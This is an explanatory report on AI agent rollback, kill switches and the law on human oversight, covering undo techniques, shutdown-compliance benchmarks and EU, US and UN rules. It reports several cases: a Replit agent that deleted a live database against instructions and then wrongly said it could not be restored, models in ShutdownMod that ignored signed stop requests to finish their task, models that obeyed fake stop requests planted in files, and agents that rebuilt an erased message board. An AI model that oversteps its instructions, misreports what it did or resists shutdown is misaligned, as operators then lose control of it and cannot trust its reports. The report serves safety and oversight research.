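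Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents use into five classes, adding "no effect" and "hard to recover" to the three above. Of the 203 tools that can have an effect, they rated 115, or 57%, as irreversible in their broadest use. These ratings are drafts. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI model's help, 75 stayed the same and 67 became stricter. Much of the disagreement came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could repair it, because neither is clear from a tool's name.

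*Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that developers can always roll back an agent's context (the text it is working from) by cutting off the later part, but can roll back its effects on the world only for some kinds of action. Restoring the context alone can cause new errors. If an agent pays a bill and the harness then restores its context to a point before the payment, the agent has no record of paying and may pay again.

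### Snapshots, delays and compensating steps

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that takes a snapshot, or saved copy, of an agent's context and working files together each time the agent makes a decision. An agent that gets stuck can return both to an earlier point and try again, with a summary of what went wrong. Agents with this tool finished more of 82 engineering tasks than agents that carried on from their mistakes, started again from the beginning or had a second model review each action. But the tool can't restore files outside the agent's workspace, recall a network request or reverse a change in an outside service.

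Delayed execution keeps an action reversible for a while. An email program can hold each message before sending it, and a server can move deleted folders to a bin. If the delay is shorter than the total time to detect, decide and stop, the number of harmful actions that take effect is

rate of action × (total time − delay)

If an agent writes 20 wrong emails an hour and stopping it takes three hours, 60 go out. A one-hour hold on each email cuts this to 40, and a three-hour hold cuts it to zero. The hold also delays correct emails, so it suits newsletters better than urgent warnings.

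For a task spread over several services, engineers often use the saga pattern, in which every step has a compensating step that makes up for it. If a step fails, the software runs the compensating steps for all completed steps in reverse order. *POLAR* (2026) traces the pattern to a 1987 paper by Garcia-Molina and Salem.

| Step | Action | Compensating step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reserve a room | Release the room |
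| 2 | Pay a $2,000 deposit | Request a refund, less a $200 fee |
| 3 | Order the food | Cancel the order |
| 4 | Announce the date to 300 guests | None, though the agent can send a correction |

Suppose the caterer has no staff on that date, so step 3 fails. The harness requests the refund before releasing the room, because the venue needs the reservation number to process the refund. The company loses $200. If the agent had announced the date first, guests might already have bought train tickets, so the irreversible step should come last.

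The harness has to record each step as it goes so that it can identify which steps to compensate for after a crash. Compensating steps can also fail, for example if the venue refuses the refund, and a person then has to take over.

*POLAR* describes two systems that apply these ideas to agents. In SagaLLM, a language model writes the compensating steps when it plans the work. STRATUS keeps a stack of executed actions that an "Undo Agent" can reverse. If SagaLLM's model misunderstands a step, it may also write the wrong compensation for that step, so engineers should test important compensations beforehand.

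### What happens when agents try to recover

Recovery is often hardest when an agent is interrupted in the middle of a change. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) interrupted agents at different points in business tasks such as payments and database updates. It counted a recovery only if the agent had been able to do the same task without the interruption. The table gives results for two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, on four multi-part tasks.

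| When the fault occurred | Recovered by simply retrying | Recovered by checking first, then retrying |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 77% | 77% |
| Halfway through the change | 0% | 26% |
| After the change, but before the confirmation arrived | 43% | 75% |

All the recoveries from half-finished changes came from one task, in which the agent could see which part was complete and continue from there. In another task, the agent could see the problem but had no permitted way to remove a leftover lock file. An operator who stops an agent at an arbitrary moment may create this kind of half-finished state. A harness should therefore let a short step finish before it pauses the agent, unless the step is dangerous.

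A lost confirmation causes a different error. If a payment service charges a customer $1,200 and its reply gets lost, an agent that retries charges the customer twice. Across the 12 tasks in the test, the two models recovered from lost confirmations by retrying only 21% of the time, and 58% of the trials produced a duplicate payment, message or other effect.

An old and simple remedy is to give each request an identifier and have the service ignore any later request with the same one. When every service in the test did this, recovery rose to 97% and the duplicates disappeared. The identifier works only if the service checks it, so this protection depends more on the companies that run the services than on the agent.

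Undoing an agent's mistake can also destroy a person's work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent change a file, added a later change by someone else, and then restored the original from a snapshot, which erased the later change every time. A method that merged the two versions kept the later change when it was in a different paragraph, and left the file alone when both changes affected the same line. In a similar test with Git, which programmers use to track versions of code, a command meant to undo the agent's change removed a colleague's newer one and kept the agent's. Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to expose problems, so the tests don't measure how common such losses are.

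The software investor Jason Lemkin reported that in July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to change nothing. The agent then told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would keep development databases separate from live ones. An agent's statement about whether its action can be undone is a guess unless someone has tested the restore.

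### Do models stop when someone tells them to?

Some companies want their models to stop when told to. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft from September 2026, bars the company's models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). The 37-page draft should guide the development of Microsoft's models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*).

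In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested whether current models comply with requests to stop. They inserted a stop request into recordings of agents at work and asked each of seven models to respond. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from the operator. In 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply between 0.8% and 3.6% of the time, depending on the set of tasks.

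Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller test without signatures, and another in which they hid false stop requests in files the agents read. The table gives the results for command-line tasks.

| Model | Did not stop, signature available | Did not stop, no signature | Obeyed a false request, no signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
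| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without signatures, the models that stopped most readily for a real operator also tended to stop for a fake one. An attacker could use this to switch off an agent that guards a network, so obeying every stop request is not safe either.

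Some resistance remained even with signatures. On recorded sessions with real developers, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the signature was valid. Models often explained that the task came first or was nearly finished. When a budget warning told Kimi K3 to stop immediately, it took the warning as a reason to "quickly apply the fix". In the tests without signatures, 77% of the failures were silent, meaning the model neither stopped nor refused.

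These tests measure how models respond to a message. They don't show whether a model would resist a shutdown that the harness enforces, and the reasons models give may not be the real ones. But even a low rate of ignored requests matters when there are many agents. If 1% of agents ignore a stop request, sending it to 1,200 agents leaves about 12 running.

The harness can first ask the agent to stop, which gives the agent a chance to finish a step or close a file. If the agent is still running after, say, 30 seconds, the harness ends the agent's program. An agent that doesn't cooperate may make the stop less tidy, but it can't prevent the stop unless it can change the harness.

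### Kill switches in unfamiliar settings

Engineers design stops and rollbacks for failures they can imagine, but agents increasingly work in settings where nobody has seen them fail. Perez adds that a sufficiently capable system could strategically bypass or resist a stop. In a mild example, OpenAI's agents rebuilt their erased message board.

Some failures also offer no clear moment to stop the system. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine. It sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked for them, and after a month the business had lost money. A later version at the *Wall Street Journal* lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. No single discount would have set off an alarm, and restoring the agent's files would not have recovered the PlayStation.

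A rule can stop a system even when no one knows what has gone wrong. Closing the shop once its losses reached $100 would have worked whatever the cause, and a linked position limit would have stopped Knight's router without anyone knowing about Power Peg. These rules cover only what someone can count, such as money, messages or deleted files.

A system can also treat anything unfamiliar as irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi's software does this with every tool it does not recognise, so a person has to approve the tool's use. A familiar tool can still do harm in an unfamiliar sequence, so the software also requires approval before an agent that has read data sends anything to a destination not on an approved list. In recorded test runs, this rule would have paused all 29 attacks that the researchers could link to a particular action, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that required approval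 before every change. The difference came entirely from treating web visits as a possible way to leak data. The software would also have required approval an average of about 1.6 times per harmless run.

Perez responds to resistance by assuming that some stops will fail. Every place where someone could halt an agent should have its own working stop, and essential services need a fallback that doesn't depend on AI. If the agent's operator cannot end its program, the cloud company may still be able to cut its network connection, and the bank can refuse its payments. But if all three stops rely on the same administrator's password, they all fail if the agent obtains it.

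Operators can also rehearse a stop by revoking a test agent's keys without warning and timing how long outside services keep accepting its requests. They can rehearse a rollback on a copy of the system with current data. If Knight had tried its rollback this way with that morning's orders, the flag would have switched on Power Peg in the copy, where the trades would not have been real.

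## What do laws and standards require?

A law on human oversight can require a person to be present, a system to have a certain capability, or an organisation to achieve a measured result. If a bank uses AI to decide on loans, for example, the law could require it to assign someone to review refusals, to use software that lets that person overturn them, or to prove that its reviewers catch, say, 80% of wrongful refusals. A bank whose reviewers confirm every refusal without reading it could meet the first two requirements but not the third.

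### The EU AI Act

Most of the duties in the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, concern "high-risk" systems. These include AI for hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as well as AI that serves a safety function in products such as medical devices. The provider develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer uses it.

An agent that clears space on an ordinary company's server is not normally high-risk under the Act. The Act exempts military systems. Its oversight duties don't apply directly to cars or aircraft, but EU officials have to take them into account when they write the rules for those vehicles.

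*Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. The article specifies the log's contents only for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces. That log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. These fields would help someone investigate a wrongful arrest, but not a failure to identify a suspect, because the log need not keep inputs that produced no match.

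Article 12 doesn't require the log to include reasons for a decision or to show whether entries were later changed, so a database that a manager can edit without leaving a trace could fit its wording.

Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same minimum for deployers. The period must also suit the system's purpose, and other laws, such as data protection law, can change it. If a job applicant learns after eight months that an AI rejected her, the employer may already have deleted the log.

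Article 14 covers human oversight. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults,
- remain aware of automation bias,
- interpret the output correctly,
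- disregard, override or reverse the output, and
- stop the system in a safe state.

Most of this list is about making a system understandable, monitorable and correctable, but automation bias is a weakness of the reviewer. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that authorities will struggle to enforce the part on automation bias. To prove that a reviewer relied too much on the AI, an authority would often need to know the right decision, which for many decisions nobody can establish. The Act also places the awareness duty on the provider, although the deployer controls the reviewer's workload and deadlines. None of the approval experiments described earlier tested whether awareness of the bias helps people catch more errors.

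Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If deployers have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. They must report a serious incident immediately.

### Two people for one match

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it.

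The article requires separate verification but does not specify whether the second reviewer may see the first reviewer's answer. As with an agent and its guard, the second check adds little if it repeats the first one's mistakes.

The rule also has a large exception, because EU or national law can lift it for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. A false match in these areas can lead to wrongful detention.

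### When the duties apply

The duties for stand-alone systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment that postponed them came into force, according to the National Law Review. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets these dates:

| Systems | Date |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit | 2 December 2027 |
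| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Other systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers the whole type and model, so a company that lawfully sells one copy of a hiring system in November 2027 can keep selling that system afterwards without meeting the new requirements. This gives providers a reason to launch early and to avoid major improvements.

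The amendment also takes machinery, such as factory robots, out of the Act's direct requirements. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

Lawmakers gave late standards as one reason for the delay. Once the EU has published the reference of a harmonised standard, a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the duties it covers. That presumption is valuable for a phrase as open to interpretation as "effectively overseen". But the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

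The standards on logging and oversight are still drafts. CEN and CENELEC released the logging standard, part 1 of their *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), for comment in May 2026 and list its publication date as 30 May 2027. That would leave companies about six months before the first deadline. The comment period for part 3, on human oversight, ended on 7 October 2026, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Adam Leon Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that a separate international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft by June.

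### Wrong assumptions about oversight

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, published *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* in September 2025. The paper discusses mistaken assumptions about human oversight. It offers no legal interpretation, but several of its cases are directly relevant to what the AI Act requires.

| Assumption | What happened |
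|---|---|
| Reviewers can override the system | Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups. Advisers could change the result, but some managers discouraged or banned it. |
| Reviewers want to prevent harm | Staff in Australia's "Robodebt" scheme were supposed to check automated debt notices. Performance targets rewarded the number of notices, and many staff did not check them properly. |
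| Explanations improve oversight | In an experiment with 220 clinicians, wrong advice on antidepressants did more harm when it came with a simple explanation. |
| A person's final say makes a decision human | Spanish police followed an algorithm's rating of domestic violence risk in 95% of cases. |

Like the 97% approval rate in Claude Code, the 95% figure is weak evidence because the ratings may usually have been right. The Polish and Australian cases are stronger evidence because they show what kept reviewers from doing their job. In both cases the obstacle was management, and better software would not have removed it.

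The EDPS also describes a study of 1,400 professionals who made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. They were no more likely to follow a system designed to be fair than a discriminatory one, and they tended to put the company's interests before fairness. A reviewer can therefore be competent, informed and free to intervene, and still leave a harmful decision in place. The paper adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research: a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, the freedom to override the system, and intentions that fit the role. Article 14 covers the first two fairly well. Article 26 covers the freedom to override by requiring reviewers to have authority, but neither article mentions the reviewer's intentions.

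### Can oversight rules make things worse?

The legal and policy scholar Ben Green made a more radical argument in a 2022 paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which the EDPS cites. He examined 41 such policies and concluded that they expect people to do things the evidence suggests they can't, such as reliably spotting an algorithm's mistakes. He argues that the policies also cause harm, because an agency can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, and blame that person when something goes wrong. Without the reviewer, the agency might never have got permission to use the algorithm.

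Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then decide whether to approve the algorithm. The EDPS similarly recommends public evaluation before deployment and a ban on systems that violate fundamental rights, no matter how many people review them.

This criticism applies only partly to the AI Act. Article 14 treats oversight as a way to reduce risks that remain after a system has met the other requirements, which include accuracy and risk management, so a provider can't lawfully use a reviewer as a substitute for an accurate system. But the Act does not require evidence that reviewers catch errors, so oversight can still make a system look safer than it is.

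Defenders of such rules can reply that defined duties at least establish who has authority and what evidence must exist. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that an organisation chart does not prove oversight. Useful evidence shows who the reviewer is, what powers that person has, which events trigger intervention, how problems are escalated and what happened. Under Article 26, a Polish manager who banned overrides would have denied advisers the authority the law requires, and a written ban would be evidence of the breach.

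The reply is convincing when someone prevented the reviewer from acting, but less so when the reviewer was free to act and noticed nothing. A named reviewer is then also convenient to blame, a role the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". Blaming the reviewer protects the technology's reputation and harms the reviewer, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver.

### Rules for automated cars

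UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, makes all three kinds of demand. A driver must be in the seat with the belt fastened, and the car must keep checking for signs, such as eye or head movements, that the driver is available. The car must also have the takeover demand and automatic stop described earlier. Finally, the regulation sets measurable tests for the car's driving. In the original version, the car must avoid a slower vehicle that cuts in ahead of it, if that vehicle's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds and the time left before a collision is more than

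closing speed / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

with the speed in metres a second. At a closing speed of 12 metres a second (43 km/h), the limit is 1.35 seconds. The regulation has no comparable test of how well drivers take over.

The UN's new regulations for fully autonomous driving require the manufacturer to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe.

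In the United States, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found no federal standards for remote assistance. Each company decides how much delay is acceptable and what qualifications its staff need. Tesla's remote staff can drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles an hour. On 31 March 2026, Markey's office announced that he had asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate and was preparing a bill that would set standards for where assistants work, what qualifications they need and how long signals may take, and would require companies to report on their operations (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Reporting would be the most useful of these measures against failures like the one in San Francisco, provided companies had to disclose how often cars request help and how long they wait for it.

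States have filled part of the gap. A 2025 Texas law requires a company to get state authorisation before running a commercial service with driverless vehicles. The company must declare that its vehicles can obey traffic laws, record data and reach a minimal risk condition if the automated system fails. It must also give emergency services a plan for dealing with the vehicles, and the state can suspend an authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public. The law requires capabilities and documents, but it sets no limit on how long a vehicle may wait for remote help or how often remote assistants may be wrong.

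California's 30-second limit for connecting first responders to a human operator is narrower but more demanding. An outsider can check it with a stopwatch, but the rule does not measure whether the operator then solves the problem.

### Weapons and human judgment

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It requires their design to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

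The directive does not define "appropriate". The US government explained in UN talks in 2018 that the right level depends on the weapon and the situation, and that judgment does not require manual control. A commander can therefore exercise judgment by deciding where, when and for how long to use a weapon, without anyone approving each target. In the terms used for other systems, the person may be in, on or over the loop.

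The other requirements are more specific. Developers must test the weapon under realistic conditions, including against opponents who adapt. If the weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or get input from an operator. Operators must be able to understand its display and have clear procedures for switching it off. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use, though the directive exempts some, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks. The department can also waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need.

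The flexible wording is practical because a ship's defences may have only seconds to stop a missile, but it also makes a violation hard to prove. The directive requires tests but doesn't set a maximum rate of targeting errors or a minimum rate at which operators must catch these errors.

### What the rules measure

| Rule | Presence of a person | Capability of the system | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
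| AI Act, Article 12 | No | Automatic logs | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Two people for biometric matches | Monitoring, overriding and stopping | No |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Competent people with authority | No | No |
| UN Regulation 157 | An available driver | Takeover demand and automatic stop | Yes, for the car's driving |
| Texas law on driverless vehicles | No | Obeying traffic laws and stopping safely | No |
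| California's hotline rule | A human operator | No | Yes, an answer within 30 seconds |
| US market access rule for brokers | No | Automatic blocking of orders over set limits | No |
| Directive 3000.09 | Senior reviewers for most weapons | Scope for human judgment | Tests, but no pass mark |

Only two of these eight rules set a numerical pass mark, and neither measures how often a person catches an error. Utah's agreement for Legion Health's AI comes closer by setting thresholds for how often doctors must agree with the AI. But these thresholds measure the AI's performance, and a doctor who approved everything would help it pass.

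Legislators have an understandable reason to avoid requiring measured results. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that the usual compliance tests cannot easily establish whether oversight is effective. An inspector can confirm in minutes that a stop button or a training certificate exists. Testing whether reviewers catch errors takes longer, and the result for one hospital may not apply to another with different staff and workloads.

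A regulator could require deployers to plant known errors among an AI's recommendations and report how many their reviewers catch. Some airports already test luggage screeners this way, using a method called threat image projection, which the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends as a model. The X-ray machine occasionally adds a picture of a weapon to an image of someone's luggage. Screeners learn immediately whether they missed it, and managers can see how often each screener misses one.

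As with attacks planted to test a monitor, a sample of 100 errors could be enough. If reviewers caught 90, that would be good evidence that their true catch rate is above 80%. Someone outside the company should choose the errors, because the company could pick obvious ones. The company would also have to repeat the test after a major change to the system or to the reviewers' workload.
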